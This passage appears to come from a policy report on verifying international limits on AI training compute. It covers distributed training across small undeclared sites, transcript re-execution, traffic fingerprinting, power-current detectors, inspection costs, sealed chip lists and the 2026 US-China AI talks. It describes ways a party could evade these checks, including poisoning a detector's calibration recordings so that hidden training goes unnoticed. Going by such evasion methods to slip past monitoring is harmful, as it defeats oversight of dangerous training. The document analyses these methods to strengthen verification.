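Limits on training also come too late for a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Its weights may take up about a terabyte, and nobody could prove that the owner had deleted every copy. If the model could do AI research, it might also speed up the fall in computing needs without any large training run.

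### Training across many small sites

Better algorithms reduce the total number of chips needed, and distributed training reduces how many must be in one place. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step over very fast links. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for multiple steps. The sites then exchange and average compressed summaries of their changes, which can work over an ordinary internet connection.

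Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated how far a party could get in up to two years with sites too small to declare under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Each site had at most 16 H100-equivalents and a 100-megabit connection, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

| Operations | Sites | Hardware cost | Operations for an equally good model trained in one place |
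|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last column shows how much the party loses by working this way. The copies at different sites diverge between exchanges. Each site also has too little memory for a very large model, so the party has to train a smaller one on more data than is ideal. In the largest case, these two problems waste about four-fifths of the computation. The party would also have to obtain about 75,000 H100s secretly, which a register of chip production should make very difficult. For a limit of 10²⁴ operations, however, two small sites would be enough, and neither would have to be declared.

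These results come from a simulation of training. Rahman extrapolated from published experiments and thinks the extrapolations mostly underestimate what a party could achieve. The latest experiment used to check the simulator was the training run of a model called Covenant-72B, which spent 94.5% of its time computing rather than waiting for data. Its developers compressed the data exchanged during training 146-fold with negligible loss of quality.

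Lowering the declaration threshold would cover more of these sites, but inspectors would have far more places to visit. Rahman recommends adding a threshold for memory. A threshold based only on speed would count 50 older A100s as equal to about 16 H100s. But the A100s, with 80 gigabytes each, have three times as much total memory, which lets a site train a larger model.

An agreement could also make declared chips less suitable for joint training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing them into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod but very slow ones between pods. The slow links could carry text for users but not the data that pods exchange in ordinary training. Inspectors could check the cables and watch them with cameras, without seeing any code.

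A single pod of 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 226 days at 40% utilisation. The method is therefore better suited to higher compute limits, though progress in distributed training may make it ineffective even there.

### Accounting for what the chips did

If parties keep large stocks of chips, the verifier has to show that too little computing time is left over for a prohibited run. The capacity figure determines how much of the time the verifier has to account for. In a year, 100,000 H100s would need 79% of their computing time to perform 10²⁷ operations, so the verifier only has to confirm that more than 21% went to permitted work. For a limit of 10²⁶ operations, that share rises to 92%, and for 10²⁴, to 99.92%.

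A verifier can confirm declared work by repeating some of it. Shavit would require the party to keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate copies of the model weights. To check a transcript, the verifier would repeat a short stretch of the training from it and compare the resulting weights with a snapshot that a chip saved at a random time. The two should match if the transcript is genuine. The weights depend so closely on the data and settings that inventing a second history that leads to the same weights would probably be very hard.

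Repeating everything would take as much computing as the original work, and small differences between machines mean that even a faithful repeat may not match exactly. The party also won't want to hand over its data and model. The repeat would therefore have to run in a data centre that both sides trust to keep secrets, and none exists yet.

Matching a transcript also doesn't show how much computing the run used. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations might take 1.5 × 10²⁵. If a party claimed this overhead but avoided it, the party could use the spare 5 × 10²⁴ operations for secret work.

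Shavit's scheme depends on a complete list of chips, because inspectors use it to choose which chips to visit. Without one, inspectors can still confirm that a particular job took place by repeating the declared work, but they can't rule out another job on unlisted chips.

### Records of network traffic

A verifier could also monitor the traffic on every link between a data centre and the outside world. In the scheme from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, devices on these links send the verifier only fingerprints of the traffic, while the party being checked keeps the traffic itself. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random requests for the matching data would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

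*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that verifiers need more detail than totals, such as the share of computing that went to training, because totals would reveal too little about whether a party had secretly trained or used a forbidden model.

Nobody has built the complete device. According to the design paper, a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration version. The device is mainly meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving over the network, so it would not directly prevent the work. Someone could still carry a finished model out on a disk, so guards would have to search people and equipment. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no cable or radio link bypassed the devices.

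This check relies less on the chip list than Shavit's does. Unlisted chips in the building would have to use the same monitored cables, so their results could show up as traffic that the declared work doesn't explain. The verifier would need to know every cable at the site, and would learn nothing about sites it didn't know existed.

### Recognising declared work from a chip's current

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no access to a chip's software during monitoring. Earlier power measurements were meant to limit how much hidden work a chip could do. Kimpson's method instead uses the pattern of the current, which changes with the type of work. A probe clamped around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, ran a small language model, trained it or did other calculations.

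Kimpson fitted a detector only to activity that an operator might declare: reading users' prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The detector flagged anything that looked different as suspicious, so it needed no examples of prohibited training or of the tricks an operator might use to hide it.

The experiment used five such tricks, including alternating training with ordinary use and running both at once. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a separate test on recordings from another day, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with text generation, usually within about three seconds.

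These results are strong, but they come from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than the models an agreement would cover. Most of the detection rates came from the data used to develop the method, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adjusted the tricks to fool it.

Kimpson also describes two other 2026 studies, which built their detectors from examples of training. They identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but some disguised forms of fine-tuning reduced detection to 43% in the first study and to between 48% and 88% in the second. An extra test in the second study restored detection to at least 98%. Kimpson's recordings did not include these disguises.

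The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If inspectors forgot to record the chip sitting idle, the detector raised an alarm almost every time the chip was idle, so they would notice the mistake. A dishonest operator could do more damage by adding training to the recordings that inspectors use to set the alarm level. Adding 18 windows of training, 90 seconds in total, made the detector miss all the training in the run that was hardest to distinguish from declared work. The detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have seen nothing wrong. They would have to watch what the chip was doing throughout the recording, and later test the detector with training that closely resembled permitted work.

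An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran calculations unrelated to AI, so a party would have to declare and record every kind of work it did. Large cloud companies, whose customers run whatever they like, would find this difficult.

False alarms could also become a problem. The detector raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work, nearly all of it idle time. At the same rate, probes on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, and probes on a random sample of 717 would still produce about 80. Inspectors would need a stricter rule for raising alarms or a quick way to dismiss most of them. They would also need a complete chip list to decide where to put the probes, since a party could train on an unlisted chip without disturbing any probe.

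## What inspections cost and what they reveal

All of these checks require the host to let inspectors near equipment it would rather keep private. In 2023, Shavit and Baker each estimated that a worldwide system would need a number of checks comparable to the IAEA's inspections. Their estimates depend heavily on how many chips a violation requires and how long one check lasts.

### Two estimates of the work

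Shavit's estimate of 232,000 checks a year is based on training runs of about 10²⁵ operations and 10 million chips worldwide. Shavit expected an inspector to manage at least 1,000 checks a year, especially if operators brought the chips to a central place. The system would then need about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

Baker assumed a much larger stock of 2.5 billion chips and a violation using 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. A 90% chance of detecting it would take 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. Baker estimated that IAEA inspectors examine 140,000 items a year in addition to the 25,000 seals, assuming that they visit 80% of 700 facilities and look at 250 items in each. Inspectors of AI chips would therefore examine from one-third as many items as the IAEA does to three and a half times as many.

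Baker also estimated how much output inspections would cost:

- Nuclear energy makes up 0.4% of world output. If each plant loses two days of production a year to inspections, the loss is about 0.002% of world output.
- To detect a violation involving 10,000 chips, inspectors have to check about 0.023% of all chips each year, whatever the size of the stock.
- If each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day, AI chips lose 0.006% of their annual output.
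- Baker then assumed, very cautiously, that AI chips produce the whole of world output, so the loss is 0.006% of that too. This is three times the nuclear figure.

Baker describes these figures as extremely rough. They are also based on the assumption that inspectors can monitor chip factories without stopping production, and the cost could be much higher if production has to stop.

### The same calculation for 2026

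The stock that Shavit imagined, ten million chips at three times the speed of an H100, now exists. It amounts to 30 million H100-equivalents, and the growth rates given earlier put the world's stock at 31 to 33 million by mid-2026. Baker's assumed stock is still about 80 times too large, and the violation he assumed is now too large as well. He based the violation on PaLM, which Google trained on about 6,000 chips over two months. Ten thousand H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 50 times as many as PaLM needed.

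The table repeats the calculation for a stock of 32 million H100s. It assumes 90-day runs at 40% utilisation, a new sample every quarter and a 90% chance of detection each time. It spreads the checks over 1,000 sites, which is within the estimated range for the number of data centres above 10 megawatts.

| Training limit (operations) | Checks a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 checks each | Checks per site on each visit |
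|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 918,000 | 918 | 229 |
| 10²⁵ | 92,000 | 92 | 23 |
| 10²⁶ | 9,200 | 9 | 2 |

Under the two higher limits, getting to the sites would probably take more staff than checking the chips. Visiting 1,000 sites four times a year would mean 4,000 visits. The IAEA carried out 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, or about ten per inspector. At that rate, 4,000 visits would take nearly 400 inspectors. The number needed may be lower, because a full inventory at a large nuclear plant can occupy up to ten inspectors for one or two weeks, and 23 chip checks should take less time and fewer people.

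Including smaller sites would raise the number of visits further, to at least 40,000 a year if inspectors went quarterly to each of the 10,000 or more known data centres above 100 kilowatts. Inspectors would have to visit a random selection instead. As with sampling racks, this makes it easier to miss chips that a party has removed from only a few sites.

Inspectors' salaries would be a small part of the cost. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts salaries for nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Even at the top of that range, salaries for 400 inspectors would total $52 million a year, while 32 million H100s at $30,000 each are worth about $960 billion.

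A verifier may find it harder to recruit inspectors than to pay them. A technician can read serial numbers, but finding altered firmware or interpreting records of training runs would require better-paid specialists. Senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The body that inspects chemical plants already loses experienced people because it limits their employment to seven years.

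The time per check is the least certain part of these estimates. Shavit's pace works out to four or five checks per working day. Reading a chip's built-in key might take a minute, while a thorough search for tampering could take hours. Neither estimate gives a time for liquid-cooled racks such as the NVL72, where staff would have to shut down a tray, disconnect it from the coolant and remove the metal plate that cools the chip before they could see it.

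The amount of computing that operators lose to inspections depends on the procedure. Under a training limit of 10²⁴ operations, 918,000 checks that each stopped 100 chips for a day would lose as much computing as leaving about 250,000 H100s permanently idle. If each check stopped only one tray of four chips for an hour, the loss would be equivalent to about 420 idle H100s. An agreement with a low training limit would therefore need a quick electronic check for most of the sample, with only a few chips opened up for closer examination.

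### What a list, a visit and a power record disclose

Inspections also reveal some of the host's secrets. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and strategy, describes what a monitor could learn about a rival's computing while checking compliance with a limit on training. The table applies this analysis to three kinds of evidence about declared capacity.

| Evidence | What it contains | What a rival could work out |
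|---|---|---|
| Chip list | Number, model and location of the chips, and perhaps who uses them | Total strength, the main customers, and which buildings to attack first |
| Site visit | Layout, network links, cooling, power supply and guards | Bottlenecks, weak points and how a company organises large training runs |
| Power record | Load over time, including outages | When large jobs start and stop, how reliable the equipment is, and how quickly the state could put more computing to use |

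The evidence reveals more when combined than each piece does alone. A site whose tenant is missing from the list might be doing military work, and a sudden rise in its power use during a crisis would strengthen that suspicion. A rival could combine the inspection data with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. It could also keep the data and analyse them again years later with better AI, so the host can't judge the full harm of disclosure when it hands the data over.

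Missile inspections exposed less unrelated information because the silos served no other purpose. *War on the Rocks*, citing the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contrasts missiles with biotechnology. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector may see valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. Data centres are somewhere in between. They are large and easy to recognise, but one cluster may serve a commercial laboratory, an intelligence agency and ordinary customers.

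States have disclosed sensitive locations before, including those of nuclear weapon bases, and Baker concludes that they could accept the same for data centres.

START I allowed either side to suspend almost all verification in a crisis while it dispersed its nuclear forces to protect them from attack. A similar clause in a compute agreement would leave a serious gap, because 100,000 H100s could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

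### Sealed lists

A party can commit itself to a chip list without showing all of it, by using digital fingerprints called hashes. Shavit uses them for model weights and training records, and they would work for a chip list as follows:

1. For each chip, the party writes an entry with the serial number, model, site and position, and adds a long random number.
2. It calculates a hash of each entry and gives the verifier only the hashes. The random number prevents the verifier from finding out what an entry contains by trying likely serial numbers.
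3. The two sides draw a random sample, and the party reveals the entries selected.
4. The verifier recalculates their hashes. If the party has changed an entry since making the declaration, the hash will not match.
5. Inspectors visit the chips in the revealed entries.

Floor-to-list checks also work with a sealed list. When inspectors pick a chip in the hall, the operator has to reveal its entry. If there is no entry, the chip is undeclared.

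Sealing the list entries protects serial numbers, positions and customers better than it protects locations. If the list has 100,000 chips and each sample opens 717 entries, more than 99% stay sealed each time. But sealing does little to hide large sites. If the chips are spread evenly over ten sites, the first sample will almost certainly include chips from all ten. A site with only 100 chips has a 49% chance of staying out of one sample and about a 6% chance of staying out of four.

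Concealing the entries in a party's chip list also makes other checks harder. The verifier can't calculate total capacity unless the party reveals how many chips of each model it has, and can't sample each model separately unless the entries carry a visible model label. The verifier also can't compare the list with manufacturers' records to find undeclared chips. The parties could show serial numbers only to an international body, but they would have to trust that body to keep them secret.

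### Covers, neutral sites and shared equipment

Hosts can limit what inspectors see during a visit, an arrangement known as managed access. In New START inspections, the host opened the front end of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Hosts have also escorted inspectors throughout visits and examined their equipment on arrival.

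The IAEA has placed cameras and inspectors near sensitive centrifuges under similar precautions. According to a passage Baker quotes, as of 1998 the agency had reported no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure since 1970. That is encouraging, but successful spying could have gone undetected.

Inspectors in a data centre can still read a chip's key if the host covers screens, customer names and cables. But covering the cables hides which chips can work together, which matters if the agreement limits the size of clusters or the speed of links between them.

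Shavit's neutral inspection site would keep inspectors out of the building. Staff could remove the storage drives, which may hold customer data, before sending a server away. However, the party might substitute another chip, and the hardware would be out of use for longer. If each of the 92,000 checks needed under a limit of 10²⁵ operations kept a four-chip tray away for a week, about 7,000 chips would be out of use at any time.

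Inspectors' instruments also raise suspicion. The host may fear that a meter or key reader contains a hidden transmitter, while inspectors won't trust a device that the host supplies. The two sides could build several identical devices together and seal them. At each inspection, they would choose one at random, and each side could take another home to dismantle. A side that had tampered with many of the devices would risk discovery. This would take years of joint work, and anyone who dismantles a device may also find ways to deceive it.

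*War on the Rocks* calls for all such systems to be "filterable", meaning that the host could check what information a device collects, keeps and passes on, instead of relying on inspectors' promises to ignore information they don't need. According to the article, nobody knows whether this could work against a determined state.

Remote checks built into the chips could avoid many visits. They need better protection first, because a well-resourced attacker could extract a present-day chip's secret key and use it to fake the chip's location. Counting chips in person requires physical access but could begin almost immediately with current technology, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*.

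### Four views on how much access is needed

Baker is cautiously optimistic about secrecy. He calls a problem manageable if a successful nuclear verification system faced one at least as difficult. He thinks the problems of verifying AI chips would meet that standard if governments first developed secure, affordable ways to inspect chips that protect private data, and set up a limited verification system that they could quickly expand.

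The IAEA grew in this way, starting with research reactors, then inspecting all declared nuclear facilities and later looking for undeclared ones. States once regarded short-notice inspections as an unacceptable violation of their sovereignty, but the IAEA now relies on them. Some of this growth came only after the failure in Iraq, and governments may not get a similar warning about AI in time to act on it.

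*War on the Rocks* is less optimistic and argues that the problems will make one another worse. More access gives the verifier more assurance but exposes more secrets. If the host restricts access to protect those secrets, the verifier becomes less certain, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use this uncertainty to demand even more access. Better AI doesn't resolve the conflict, because it helps both to detect violations and to extract secrets from the data.

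According to the article, the nuclear comparison also may not fully apply to AI. Some nuclear treaties worked partly because neither side could defend itself against the other's weapons. A state that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to let its rival see what it was doing.

This argument is strongest for checks on how a party uses its chips, because those checks can expose a company's methods. A capacity check doesn't have to examine software or data, and random sampling limits how much of the list inspectors see. But the total can't stay secret, because the declaration is supposed to state it.

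Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose relying mainly on continuous monitoring, with inspections as a backup. They studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Where an international organisation did the inspecting, it used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Their proposed network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, because states are often unwilling to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally.

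The treaty data show what states have accepted, not which method detects more violations. Remote monitoring would miss small diversions, so inspectors would have to visit sites at random even when the readings look normal. Andersson Sundén and colleagues include routine visits only for the most important facilities. Their network would also collect the kind of long-term records that prompted concerns raised in *War on the Rocks*.

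States could instead give up most of the secrecy and station inspectors inside AI companies, where they would work alongside the staff and have read-only access to internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. The companies already keep most of these records, so this would need no new technology. The argument for accepting such an intrusion is that rivals can already learn a lot through hacking, bribery and departing employees.

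That argument probably understates the loss, because permanent access would be easier and more complete than espionage. The country with the more advanced companies would give away the most. Military projects would be especially hard to open to inspection. Inspectors could check whether every recorded job ran on a declared chip, but they would learn nothing about a secret site whose jobs were missing from the company's records.

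Past inspections have been at least as intrusive. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. However, both groups watched the gates of weapons factories and did not read the staff's messages.

### Three inspections or seven

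In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the US government wanted seven.

According to *War on the Rocks*, each number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than a calculation by technical experts. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, such as how inspections should work, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that would have required inspections.

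Seven inspections would not have settled the technical question. In a hypothetical year with 50 suspicious tremors, one of them a test, three random inspections would have had a 6% chance of finding the test and seven a 14% chance. Choosing the most suspicious tremors would have improved the odds, but seven inspections still could not have guaranteed finding it.

For chips, the corresponding choice is the detection probability. Raising it from 90% to 99% doubles the work and the number of entries the party has to reveal. The formula gives the work and disclosure each level requires, but it can't determine which level a government should accept.

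Whether a 50% chance of detection per inspection is enough depends partly on what the government fears. If chips stay missing for a year, four quarterly samples give a 94% chance of detection overall, which might satisfy a government worried about permanent diversion. But if even one 90-day training run would be intolerable, there may be only one inspection while it is under way, leaving just a 50% chance of detecting the missing chips in time.

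When the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear facilities, it accepts a lower detection probability at the declared ones and inspects them less often. Baker suggests that the IAEA did this partly to keep total costs from rising. The same policy would be riskier for AI chips, because a data centre is easier to hide than a plant that could turn diverted nuclear material into a bomb.

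### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun talks on AI, but the commitments they had announced by 21 November 2026 did not include chip declarations or inspections. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two countries would meet for the dialogue by November.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

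Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

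Donald Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Chips remained a source of conflict. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that China's official account of the meeting did not mention AI chips.

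A channel for reporting incidents requires neither a chip list nor visits. The example agreement in *War on the Rocks* would go much further and require each side to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. To build up verification gradually, as Baker recommends, the two governments could first exchange the locations of their largest data centres. Satellites can already find most of these, so the exchange would reveal little, but it would give each side a first declaration to check.
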